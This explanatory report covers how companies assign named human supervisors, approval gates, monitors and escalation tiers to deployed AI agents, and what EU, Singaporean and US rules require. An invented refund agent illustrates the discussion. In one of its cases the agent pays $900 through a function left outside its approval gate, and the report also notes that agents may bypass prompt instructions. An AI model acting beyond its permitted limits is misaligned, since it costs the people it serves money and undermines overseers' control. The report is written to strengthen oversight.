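# Human supervisors and escalation paths for deployed AI agents, and how the arrangement is tested

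## What supervising a deployed AI agent involves

A deployed agent is an AI system that acts on real systems in several steps, without a person directing each step. Companies use these agents to answer customers, process invoices, restart servers and pay refunds. Supervising an agent means being accountable for what it does and having the power to stop or restrict it. Many organisations now give that job to one identified person for each agent, called the named supervisor.

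A written policy sets out what the agent may do, and any action or attempted action outside it is a deviation. A monitor is software that tracks the agent's actions and flags some of them for a person. Cases that the supervisor should not settle alone go up an ordered chain of more senior people, and each step in the chain is an escalation tier. An audit trail is a lasting record of what the agent did and who decided what about it. Some laws require parts of this arrangement, but a company also has a commercial reason for it, because the agent spends the company's money and writes to its customers.

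### From answers to actions

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines an agent as a model that directs its own work and use of tools instead of following a fixed script. The agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs a person. In Anthropic's example, a user asks Claude to submit the receipts from a business trip. Claude reads each photo, identifies the amount and vendor, assigns a category and files the claim in the company's expense system. If the system rejects a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, Claude might ask whether it should look up the expense policy before trying again.

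When a chatbot gets the refund rules wrong, whoever reads its answer can still notice the mistake before acting on it. An agent pays the refund itself, so nobody can catch the mistake first unless a review step is added. Errors can also spread over several steps. As ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* points out, each step in a sequence may look reasonable in isolation, so a reviewer who sees one step at a time could approve them all.

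Some effects are also hard to undo. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) ranks agents on five levels by what they can reach and change. An agent that can only write drafts or pending records sits on the fourth level, because a person can easily amend those. Payments and final submissions belong to the fifth, where actions are hard to undo. Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action itself, whoever authorised it, so a manager's approval makes a payment legitimate but no easier to recover.

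It is uncertain how often agents take irreversible actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls, each a single request from a model to outside software. Claude classified only 0.8% of them as irreversible, a category that would include sending an email to a customer. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where people can often undo a bad edit. An agent whose main job is to pay people would have a much higher share of irreversible calls.

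### The refund agent

The example from here on is an invented agent that decides refund requests for an online retailer. It makes 10,000 decisions a day, or about seven a minute around the clock. It may pay refunds of up to $200 within 30 days of purchase on its own, but must get a person's permission for anything larger or later.

The deviation rates used here are assumptions, chosen as round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. One decision in 100 is a minor deviation, which is small, contained and reversible. One in 2,000 is a major deviation, which is costly, hard to reverse or harmful to outsiders. On an average day of 10,000 decisions, there are 100 minor deviations and five major ones, and the other 9,895 decisions follow the policy.

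### Three ways to place a person

The strictest arrangement has a person approve every action before it happens. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, works this way by default. This suits a programmer watching one agent. At the retailer it would mean 10,000 approvals a day, which would take 83 hours even at 30 seconds each. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls approval of each action impossible by construction for an agent that plans and acts across a long task.

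In the second arrangement, a person approves some actions and the rest go through automatically. Users of Anthropic's Claude apps can set a permission for each kind of action (always allow, needs approval, or block), so Claude may, for example, read a calendar freely but need approval to send an invitation. Similarly, the refund agent can issue small, recent refunds on its own, but larger or later ones stop at an approval gate, where the system cannot proceed until a person allows it. Safin and Balta call a fixed pause of this kind a checkpoint and distinguish it from a pause that the agent starts itself because its confidence is low or the case falls outside its scope. The retailer needs fixed checkpoints for large sums because an agent that has misread the policy may be confident about a $900 refund and therefore not pause on its own.

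In the third arrangement, the agent acts while a person watches and can step in. Babak Hodjat, chief AI officer of the IT services company Cognizant, describes the move towards it in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*. At first, people at Cognizant had to approve transactions that its internal agents initiated. As trust grows, the company lets agents make more decisions themselves, and the system flags unusual transactions, such as those that are out of scope, for a person to review. Sometimes a second agent flags them.

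Practitioners call the person who approves an agent's actions a "human in the loop" and the person who watches the agent a "human on the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the first phrase to aviation, where the person prevents unintended harm; to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential acts; and to machine learning, where the person's feedback also trains the model. These different origins may explain why companies mean different things by the phrase.

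Researchers also disagree about whether approving an agent's actions counts as supervision. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) follows a taxonomy by Baum and Laux in which the person in the loop is a component of the process, since no output appears without them, while the person on the loop stands outside it and can prevent, modify or override its output. On this account, only the person on the loop exercises oversight, and a routine approval gate provides none. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats in-the-loop approval as the strongest but slowest form of control, and concedes that it becomes rubber-stamping when volumes rise. It recommends layering the arrangements according to the stakes. The retailer does roughly that, with an approval gate above $200 and a monitor over everything else. Whether the gate amounts to oversight depends on whether the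 approver has the time and information to refuse.

Data from Claude Code gives some evidence of how people supervise an agent when they can choose. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the share exceeded 40%. Over a similar span, interruptions rose from 5% of the agent's turns to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the most common reasons for interrupting were to supply missing context or corrections (32%) and because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%), so a good part of the interrupting was steering. Programmers who interrupt an agent are also protecting their own work. The retailer's supervisor is a third party to thousands of exchanges between an agent and strangers, and doesn't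 have that reason to pay attention.

### Accountability without control

A supervisor can be accountable for an AI agent's results without being able to change them. A company can make someone accountable by entering their name in a register, but to control the results, that person also needs software permissions and the authority to use them. Many arrangements name a supervisor without providing either.

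IBM (2026), working with the research firm Oxford Economics, surveyed 2,000 senior technology executives between January and April 2026. Two-thirds of the chief information officers and chief technology officers among them said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. The exact share deserves some caution, because IBM sells AI and consulting to these executives and "fully" is a demanding word, but the problem is easy to recognise. For example, the retailer might name its refunds manager as supervisor when only the engineering team can pause the agent. If engineering takes two hours to answer a request, the agent makes another 833 decisions in that time, about nine of them deviations, and the manager is accountable for them all.

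An engineer who can switch off an agent may not know the refund policy it should follow, and has no duty to watch for breaches. Donna Wilczek of the software company Basware told ITPro that accountability follows "ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake". An executive who approves an agent's role answers for that design, while an employee who reviews one exception answers only for the decision they can actually make. Daria Hvizdalova, head of AI adoption at the automation company Make, wants every important workflow to have a named owner, and ITPro adds that this owner must have the authority to change or suspend it.

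Giving the supervisor permission in the software to stop the agent may not be enough. Dan Leiva, who runs an AI advisory firm, told TechTarget that the person must be able to press the red button "without penalty", or nobody will press it. These opinions come from people who sell software or advice, but they agree with research on what the job involves. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) models oversight as a loop of monitoring, deciding and intervening, and a supervisor who cannot pause the agent is missing the last part. In the same framework, overseers who detect a risk they cannot reduce themselves flag it to another layer.

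### Two refunds, from action to record

One morning, a customer asks for a $45 refund on a kettle she ordered 36 days ago. The agent issues it, although its limit is 30 days from the order date. The monitor compares the payment and order dates, flags the case and adds it to the supervisor's queue, while the agent continues with other requests. The supervisor, who manages the refunds team, opens the case that afternoon. The sum is small, only one customer is involved, and the retailer can still cancel the refund before its payment system sends it to the bank overnight. The deviation is therefore minor, and the supervisor can settle it alone. She finds that the agent counted from the delivery date, lets the refund stand as a courtesy and has the instruction corrected. The audit trail records the payment, the flag, and her decision with its reason. The higher tier gets involved only if the error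 keeps recurring.

An hour later the agent sends $900 to a customer who reports a damaged sofa. The approval gate should have held the payment, but the agent used a goodwill-payment function that pays out immediately and that the engineers had left outside the gate. The monitor flags the amount within seconds. This is a major deviation because the sum is large and the money has gone, so the software automatically pauses the agent and new requests queue for the human staff. The supervisor gets an alert, confirms that nobody authorised the payment and passes the case to the next tier, the head of customer operations.

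The head of customer operations can do things that the supervisor cannot. He removes the agent's goodwill function, orders a search for earlier payments by the same route and asks finance to try to recover the $900. The agent restarts only when he allows it. The audit trail links the timestamped records of the payment, the alert, the pause and both people's decisions.

The agent has to be paused before the supervisor decides what to do. If it kept running for 20 minutes while the supervisor read the alert, it would make about 140 more decisions, any of which could use the same open function. The pause does not recover the $900. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) classes an exchange in which the agent takes an irreversible action before it asks as notification, not control. Real incidents can also take far longer to contain than this one. Executives in IBM's survey, who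 could count only the incidents that somebody noticed, reported an average of 54 agent incidents per organisation in the previous year, meaning unintended or harmful events that needed human correction. Of these, 17% took more than four hours to contain.

Both of the retailer's refunds broke a numerical limit, which software can easily check, but a $150 refund on day 12 to a customer who falsely claimed a broken zip would break no such limit. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* observes that a person on the loop needs a signal that distinguishes bad actions from unusual ones, and the retailer may not have one for the false zip claim.

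### How common agents and named owners are

Estimates of how many organisations run agents vary with who is surveyed and what counts as running them. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports on a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Only 15% said their organisations used no agents in production. In May and June 2026, the consultancy McKinsey asked the stricter question of whether organisations were scaling agents in a given business function. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 12% of McKinsey's 1,719 respondents in 97 nations said yes for IT and 3% for manufacturing.

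Both surveys lean towards people who already work with the technology. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a U.S. Census Bureau working paper with nationally representative data, found that 18% of American firms used AI of any kind in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighted by employment, the figure was 32%, because large firms use AI more. Deployed agents are therefore common in the IT departments of big organisations but still unusual in the economy at large. In Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), 61% of the executives surveyed expected most of the agents in use within four years to be generally autonomous, with humans overseeing them.

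Ivanti's *Scaling AI in IT Operations* (2026) has the most useful 2026 figures on named owners. Ravn Research ran the survey in February and March 2026 for Ivanti, which sells software for managing IT systems. It covered 1,500 IT professionals in six countries, all at organisations of 500 people or more. Of these, 57% said their IT organisation used agents for at least several important workflows, and another 32% were piloting them. The same organisations often let AI act alone on some tasks and require human review for others. Help Net Security's *Most pros have seen AI hallucinations in IT operations* reports that half of the respondents had AI that isolates risky devices by itself, and that 55% would never rely on AI without human review for high-severity incidents.

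Of the IT professionals Ivanti surveyed, 85% said every agent and workflow in their IT organisation had a named, accountable owner, but only 42% said accountability was clear. If both questions went to the same people, at least 43% reported an owner for every agent but did not call accountability clear. Ivanti acknowledges that the answers are self-reported and unweighted, and it has a commercial interest in finding a governance gap that its products might close. But the Cloud Security Alliance's respondents were also divided over who is responsible after an agent does something unintended: 28% named security or IT, 25% development or engineering, and 18% the business or product owner, while 15% were unsure.

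## What laws and official guidance require

Few laws yet require a company to put a person in charge of an AI agent. The European Union's AI Act imposes explicit duties, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, and not before December 2027. Singapore's government has published voluntary guidance specifically on AI agents. In the United States, brokerage firms already have to supervise their business and keep records, whatever software they use.

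### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A retailer that builds and uses its own refund agent is both provider and deployer.

The European Commission's *Article 14* text, consolidated to July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. For an agent that pays refunds, a safe state would presumably mean that no payment is left half-processed.

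The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so an agent that pays people unprompted needs closer oversight than one that only drafts letters. The article is rarely more specific than this, but for remote biometric identification it requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. The law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities.

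Article 14 also requires the provider to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds this requirement hard to enforce and argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. A provider could arguably satisfy the wording with a warning in the manual, even if the deployer gives its reviewers too many cases to read.

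The European Commission's *Article 26* text requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A refunds manager who has to ask engineering to pause the agent would probably lack the necessary authority. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often point to an organisational chart and assume it meets this duty.

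Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay. They must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules of EU financial law, and they keep the logs with their other regulatory records.

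Neither article mentions escalation tiers or limits how many agents one person may oversee. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so a named supervisor backed by escalation tiers is one of several ways to comply.

### Which agents count as high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways an AI system can be high-risk. The first is if the system is a product covered by EU safety law, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party safety assessment. The second is if the system has a use listed in Annex III of the AI Act. Examples include biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The National Law Review adds credit assessment, law enforcement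 and critical infrastructure.

Many commercial agents are not high-risk under either route. Deciding whether to refund a customer for a kettle is not one of these uses, so the refund agent is probably not high-risk and Articles 14 and 26 would not bind the retailer. IAPP similarly distinguishes a chatbot that answers employees' general questions from a system that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness.

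Whether a system counts as high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the provider sets through its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The European Commission's draft treats an agent marketed for almost any task as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples promote such uses.

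A deployer can also make an agent high-risk by giving it a new use. If the retailer let its refund agent decide which customers may pay in instalments, the agent would be judging their credit. The retailer would then probably take on a provider's duties, because it had made the system high-risk. Splitting the work among several agents is unlikely to avoid this, since the law firm Arthur Cox reads the draft as assessing agentic systems as a whole. Adding a human approver doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category either. Arthur Cox describes human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems.

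The guidelines are still a draft and would not be binding even in final form. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### How the Omnibus moved the dates

The oversight duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them a few days before that date. Articles 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by product-safety law. The legislators explained that technical standards and national authorities were running late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. They did not change the wording of the two articles.

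Agents already in service when the duties start are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Companies update agents often, so many will have to decide whether a new model or tool counts as a significant change.

The Omnibus also softened a duty that does apply to the refund agent. Providers and deployers all previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now have to take measures to support that understanding. The new text contains little about agents. A list of codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems includes "Agentic AI" among the emerging technologies that no other code covers.

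### Singapore's advice for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) first published its framework for agentic AI in January 2026. The digital development ministry's launch statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), describes it as guidance. Version 1.5 followed in May, after more than 60 companies commented.

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) holds the organisation that deploys an agent, and the people who oversee it, accountable for what the agent does. It suggests dividing the work among four groups. At the retailer, senior managers would decide what the agent may do and set the escalation process. The product team would build, test and monitor the agent. The security team would set its safeguards and attack it to find weaknesses, and the staff who use it would complete their training and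 report faults. Contracts should set out the obligations of outside suppliers. If the contracts leave gaps, IMDA advises the organisation to reconsider whether the risk is acceptable.

IMDA recommends that every agent have a unique identity tied to a supervising agent, a human user or a department, but it does not insist on one named person for each agent. Tying the refund agent to "customer operations" would follow that advice, but would not establish who has to answer an alert. PwC Singapore, one of the framework's case studies, is stricter and gives its report-drafting agents a use-case owner, who is accountable for responsible use and for ensuring human oversight exists. Other teams advise on risk, build the system and review its drafts.

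The framework recommends human approval for four kinds of action:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, sending communications or making payments
- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work
- anything for which the user has asked to give permission, such as purchases above a chosen amount

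The entry on payments, read literally, would require a person to approve every refund. But elsewhere IMDA describes agents that need approval only at critical steps, such as a payment above a predefined amount. The retailer's $200 limit fits that description.

The companies in the case studies also require more human oversight when the stakes are higher. The coding assistant from the Chinese technology company Tencent can read files freely but needs permission to change them. Dayos, an automation company, lets its IT support agent settle simple requests, such as password resets. These make up 60% of tickets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. An engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix for another 30%, and the agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

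IMDA wants approval requests to be short and clear about the risk, and suggests that reviewers give written reasons for decisions on high-risk actions. It prefers that the surrounding system enforce approval, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt. If the approval process fails, for example because no supervisor is reachable, the system should refuse the action by default. For the refund agent, a $900 request would wait overnight if nobody was on duty.

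The framework covers testing oversight before and after launch. Before launch, organisations should check that the agent sends cases for approval when its policy requires it. IMDA's guidance on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, adds that they should try disallowed actions to see whether the restrictions hold. After launch, organisations should audit reviewers by tracking how often they reject or change the agent's actions and how quickly they respond. IMDA warns that few rejections may signal rubber-stamping, and very fast responses fatigue or automation bias. It also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'.

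These figures are easy to collect but hard to interpret. If 99 of every 100 requests deserve approval, a careful reviewer rejects only one more per hundred than a careless reviewer who approves everything, and that difference is hard to detect over a short period. IMDA sets no threshold for either measure. It asks organisations to keep complete, undeletable records of problematic behaviour but doesn't specify for how long.

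### Supervision rules for American brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) sets binding rules for brokerage firms in the United States. Rule 3110 requires each firm to maintain a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities law, including written procedures and an assigned supervisor for each registered person. An AI agent is not a registered person, so the rule does not literally require a supervisor for each agent, but the firm remains responsible for the business the agent carries out. In Regulatory Notice 24-09 (2024), FINRA reminded firms that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool.

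FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, warns that AI agents may act without human approval or beyond their intended authority, and that their many steps can make a result hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider where to put a person in the loop, how to track an agent's actions and decisions, and how to restrict what it can do. The report creates no new legal requirements.

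The rules on record-keeping are more exact. FINRA's Rule 4511 requires firms to keep records required by FINRA rules for six years when no other rule specifies a period. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission requires brokers to keep business communications for at least three years. If a broker's AI agent writes to customers about their accounts, the firm must keep those messages much longer than the EU's six-month minimum for logs.

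### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The legal deadlines differ in length and in whom they bind.

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Immediately, to the provider first and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days at most; 10 days after a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | With the high-risk rules |
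| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | January 2027 |
| FINRA Rule 4530 | US brokerage firms | 30 calendar days after concluding that the firm or its staff broke certain rules | Already in force |

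The two state laws apply to companies that train the most powerful models. California's law covers developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, a scale that few companies reach. A retailer that builds an agent on another company's model has no reporting duty under either law.

The EU's reporting deadlines concern serious incidents, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. If a deployer cannot reach the provider after such an incident, the deployer takes on the provider's reporting duties under Article 73. The mistaken $900 sofa refund would not qualify as a serious incident even if the agent were high-risk. The retailer would have to set its own deadlines for most of its agent's likely deviations, although data-protection law would still apply if the agent leaked customers' details.

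### Whether people can do what the rules ask

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms used by governments. Some restricted decisions made without any human involvement, while others required that a person be able to override the algorithm or play a meaningful part in the decision. Green compared these policies with research on how people use algorithmic advice and concluded that people cannot reliably provide the oversight expected of them, because they often defer to bad advice and often make matters worse when they override the algorithm.

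He also argued that such policies do harm. They make it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm, because a person is supposed to catch the errors. When something goes wrong, the front-line employee tends to get the blame, while the officials who chose the system and the company that sold it escape much of it.

Green's remedy would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, before adopting it. The public or its representatives would then review that justification and could reject it. A private retailer has no voters to consult, but it could still require evidence that its supervisor catches bad refunds before it lets an agent pay any refunds.

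His evidence is limited here because it comes mostly from algorithms that advise a human decision-maker, such as risk scores in criminal justice. A supervisor who can pause an agent or cancel a payment overnight has options that a judge reading a score does not. But the supervisor also sees far more cases, usually after the agent has acted, so the task may be no easier.

Johann Laux shares Green's doubts about individual overseers but doesn't give up on human oversight. His *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023) proposes designing institutions on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or badly motivated. Its principles include requiring overseers to justify their decisions, limiting their terms, and having groups make decisions. Practitioners have raised a similar concern about the AI Act, and one complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines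 light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea".

The AI Act and Singapore's framework both partly address the criticism. Article 26 of the Act requires competence, authority and support as well as a person's presence, and IMDA advises organisations to audit their reviewers. Neither requires a company to prove before launch that its supervisors can catch the agent's mistakes, which is the part of Green's remedy that a private company could most easily adopt.

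## Assigning a named supervisor to each agent

An agent's supervisor should be the person who runs the process the agent acts on, and the company should give that person the power to stop the agent before recording their name. In practice, companies often record the name first, because software can fill it in automatically and a register with no blanks looks complete.

### From a list of agents to a name

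The retailer starts by listing every agent that can act on its systems. If it builds agents in Copilot Studio, a Microsoft tool, it can begin with its Microsoft directory. The software consultancy Simform reports that every new Copilot Studio agent has needed an identity there since July 2026. But older agents may use another kind of registration, and the directory also includes drafts that nobody launched. The retailer therefore checks which software accounts can issue payments, email customers or change records, and asks each department which agents it uses.

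The list should show what each agent's account permits, which may be more than its designers intended. The refund agent made the $900 sofa payment through a goodwill function that its approval gate did not cover. Someone comparing the agent's payment functions with the gate before launch might have noticed this.

Next, the retailer finds out who controls the process, for example by asking who could change the refund routine tomorrow or hand the work back to human staff. Here that is the refunds manager. *AI Agents In the Workplace*, an article by lawyers in The National Law Review, places responsibility on the employee who deployed the agent for the task. That works when an employee asks an agent to draft a report and then sends it out, but it suits the refund agent less well because the engineer who launched it doesn't decide how the retailer handles refunds.

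The refunds manager then has to show that she can stop the agent. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) recommends identifying exactly what a role can authorise, alter, stop or reverse, and testing those powers from that role's own login instead of an administrator's. For this test, the refunds manager would pause a test copy of the agent and cancel a test refund. She also needs to know that she can cancel an ordinary refund only until the overnight transfer and can't cancel a goodwill payment at all. If she can't pause the agent, engineering must give her permission to do so or the retailer must choose someone else.

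The supervisor also needs a deputy to cover holidays and illness, and the retailer needs a duty rota for nights and weekends. She works about 40 of the week's 168 hours, so the agent makes roughly 53,000 of its 70,000 weekly decisions while she is off duty. A deputy on a different shift would still leave more than half the week uncovered. Everyone on the rota should pass the same test from their own login.

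Finally, the retailer records the arrangement. The consultancy McKinsey advises banks to keep a central register of agents with their access, owners and operating status, according to Infobae's *Los bancos reducen el trabajo manual con agentes de IA* (2026). It also recommends making one person accountable for each deployment's purpose, permissions, risk, incidents, life cycle and expected result.

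### A completed register entry

The refund agent's entry might look like this, with invented names and dates.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Refund agent, version 2.3, with its own software account |
| Purpose | Decides refund requests from online customers |
| Named supervisor | Helen Brandt, refunds manager |
| Deputy | Luis Ferreira, assistant refunds manager |
| Nights and weekends | Duty manager, from the customer operations rota |
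| Technical owner | Joan Whitlock, payments engineer |
| Next escalation tier | Paul Danso, head of customer operations |
| May do alone | Refund up to $200 within 30 days of purchase |
| Needs approval | Any larger or later refund |
| Can reach | Order records, refund function, customer email; no goodwill payments |
| How to stop it | Pause button in the refunds console, open to Brandt, Ferreira and the duty manager |
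| Stop test | Passed on 3 March from each person's own login |
| Supervisor appointed | 5 March |
| Brandt answers for | Acting on alerts, pausing the agent, settling minor deviations, passing on major ones |
| Others answer for | Whitlock: permissions and the approval gate. Danso: refund limits and restarts after a major deviation |
| Status | Live since 9 March; next review on 5 September or when permissions change |

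The retailer runs the stop test before the appointment, so it can show that Brandt could stop the agent when she took the job. The entry also gives other staff someone to call. Asana, which sells work-management software, surveyed 2,025 knowledge workers in the United States and Britain in 2025. A third did not know whom to contact about an AI problem, according to ITPro's *How the rise of the AI 'agent boss' is reshaping accountability*.

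### Roles in Microsoft Entra Agent ID

Microsoft Entra is a directory service that companies use to control which people and software can sign in to their systems. Its Agent ID feature gives each agent its own identity and links it to people in up to three roles. Microsoft designed these roles to separate accountability for an agent's purpose from its technical administration.

| Role | Required? | Who can hold it | Main powers |
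|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Yes | People and some types of group | Disable the agent, delete it recoverably, change its sponsors, request access for it |
| Owner | No | People and software accounts | Change settings and credentials, add owners and sponsors, disable, re-enable, restore or permanently delete the agent |
| Manager | No | One person | See the agent listed as reporting to them, request access for its user account |

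The sponsor is the closest match to a named supervisor. Brandt would be the refund agent's sponsor and Whitlock its owner. The title "manager" is misleading because someone with only that role cannot modify or delete the agent. In a security incident, Microsoft's *Assign Sponsors and Owners to Agent Identities* expects the sponsor to judge whether the agent's behaviour is normal and to authorise its suspension if necessary.

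Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether a sponsor can re-enable a disabled agent. One passage lists enabling agents among the sponsor's powers, while another reserves re-enabling for owners. The retailer should test this before launch. If sponsors can re-enable the agent, only a company rule stops Brandt from doing so without Danso's permission after a major deviation.

Entra can also block an agent's sign-in under conditions that the company sets. Simform reports that for Copilot Studio agents, this works at run time only when the agent runs in Microsoft Teams. A retailer's rule would therefore not restrict its refund agent on the company's website.

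A group can be a sponsor, and every member then has the sponsor's powers. This makes it easy to cover nights and weekends, but it doesn't settle who must answer an alert. Some groups add and remove members automatically, based on staff records. Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints* warns that sponsor rights can take up to 24 hours to work after a change to such a group. The agent might therefore make 10,000 decisions before a new deputy could stop it. The retailer could avoid this by naming Brandt and Ferreira individually and using a group only for the rota.

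If a person creates an agent and names no sponsor, Entra makes the creator the sponsor. It exempts administrators so that they don't become responsible for every agent they set up. Copilot Studio also defaults to the person who built the agent, and Simform found no documented setting for changing that default across the organisation. Microsoft notes that the sponsor of a published agent typically comes from the team that uses it, but someone has to reassign the role.

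If nobody does, the refund agent's sponsor will be an engineer, or even an outside contractor, since guest users can be sponsors. That person could disable the agent but might not recognise a bad refund, and could remain its sponsor after leaving if there is no transfer process. Such defaults may help explain why so many IT professionals in Ivanti's survey said every agent had an owner but did not call accountability clear.

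### Companies that give agents human managers

The American bank BNY gives its "digital employees" human managers, as well as logins, email addresses and performance reviews, according to Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025). BNY reported 134 of them in its *Annual Report 2025*, each made up of several agents that operate autonomously alongside people. By August 2026 there were more than 140, according to Axios' *BNY CEO tells incoming analysts to embrace AI* (2026).

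According to Microsoft, which supplies BNY with software, each digital employee has a supervisor who assigns its tasks and reviews its output. Supervisors watch a dashboard of volumes, processing times, missed transactions and approval outcomes. One digital employee corrects addresses on cross-border payments. It works out, for example, whether "York" is in Britain, South Africa or Western Australia. It then submits the corrected payment for a person to review, so "autonomously" overstates what the software does alone, at least for these payments. Checks that took five or six minutes now take less than 30 seconds.

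*Digital Employees, AI Bootcamps* (Picker and Shah, 2026) reports that Rachel Lewis, BNY's head of payment operations, oversees nine digital employees as well as thousands of people. She clearly has authority over the process, but she can hardly review every correction herself. In a case like hers, the register should name the person in charge and the people who check the work.

Microsoft also describes BNY reviewers sending back responses that had no errors because the reviewers were used to doing the work differently, so the share of responses sent back is an imperfect measure of an agent's errors. BNY and its supplier have reasons to present the arrangement favourably, and BNY's chief executive recently joined OpenAI's board. Their accounts give figures for speed, but not for how many mistakes the supervisors caught.

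Goldman Sachs offers a weaker example. Kevin Sneader, who runs its business in Asia Pacific outside Japan, said in October 2026 that young recruits now manage agents from the start (The Straits Times, *Young bankers to manage AI agents from start, Goldman exec says*). A recruit can sensibly direct an agent that helps with her own analysis, but she would rarely have the authority to halt one that moves clients' money.

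Treating an agent as an employee may also make people check its work less carefully. PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn't Answer to Anyone* (2026) describes an experiment in which Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers from Boston Consulting Group gave about 1,200 HR and finance managers identical documents containing errors. They told one group that an AI tool had written the document, another that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had, and a third that a human employee had. Among managers whose companies already put agents on the organisational chart, those told that ALEX-3 was the author caught 16% fewer errors than those told it was an AI tool. They were also 44% more likely to ask for another review instead of checking the document themselves.

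The researchers found little sign of this effect at other companies. Only about a quarter of the managers worked at companies with agents on the chart, so each group would have had roughly 100 of them if split evenly, but these are the companies most likely to copy BNY. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the employee label reduced the accountability managers assigned to individuals by nine percentage points and raised the AI's share by eight. Matthew Kropp told Fortune (2026) that "there can't actually be accountability for an AI".

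The label did not increase adoption either, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, so a company loses little by avoiding it. The retailer can copy BNY's reporting line and still register the refund agent as software under Brandt's name.

### Four conditions for an effective supervisor

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose that a person is effective at oversight if and only if they meet four conditions:

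- causal power: they can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects
- epistemic access: they know enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and how to prevent it
- self-control: they can choose any available course of action and carry it out
- fitting intentions: they want to reduce the risks, while giving suitable weight to other people's interests

Sterz and colleagues hold that anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk. They add the fourth because such a person may still be ineffective if unwilling to make the effort. The retailer can use the conditions to compare Brandt with a junior analyst proposed because he has spare time.

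| Condition | Brandt, refunds manager | Junior analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Can pause the agent and cancel ordinary refunds until the overnight transfer | Can only email engineering, which takes two hours to answer |
| Epistemic access | Sees the customer's message, the order and the payment, and knows the policy | Sees weekly totals |
| Self-control | Has time set aside for reviews and may pause the agent without asking | Reviews cases when exhausted, after a full day of other work |
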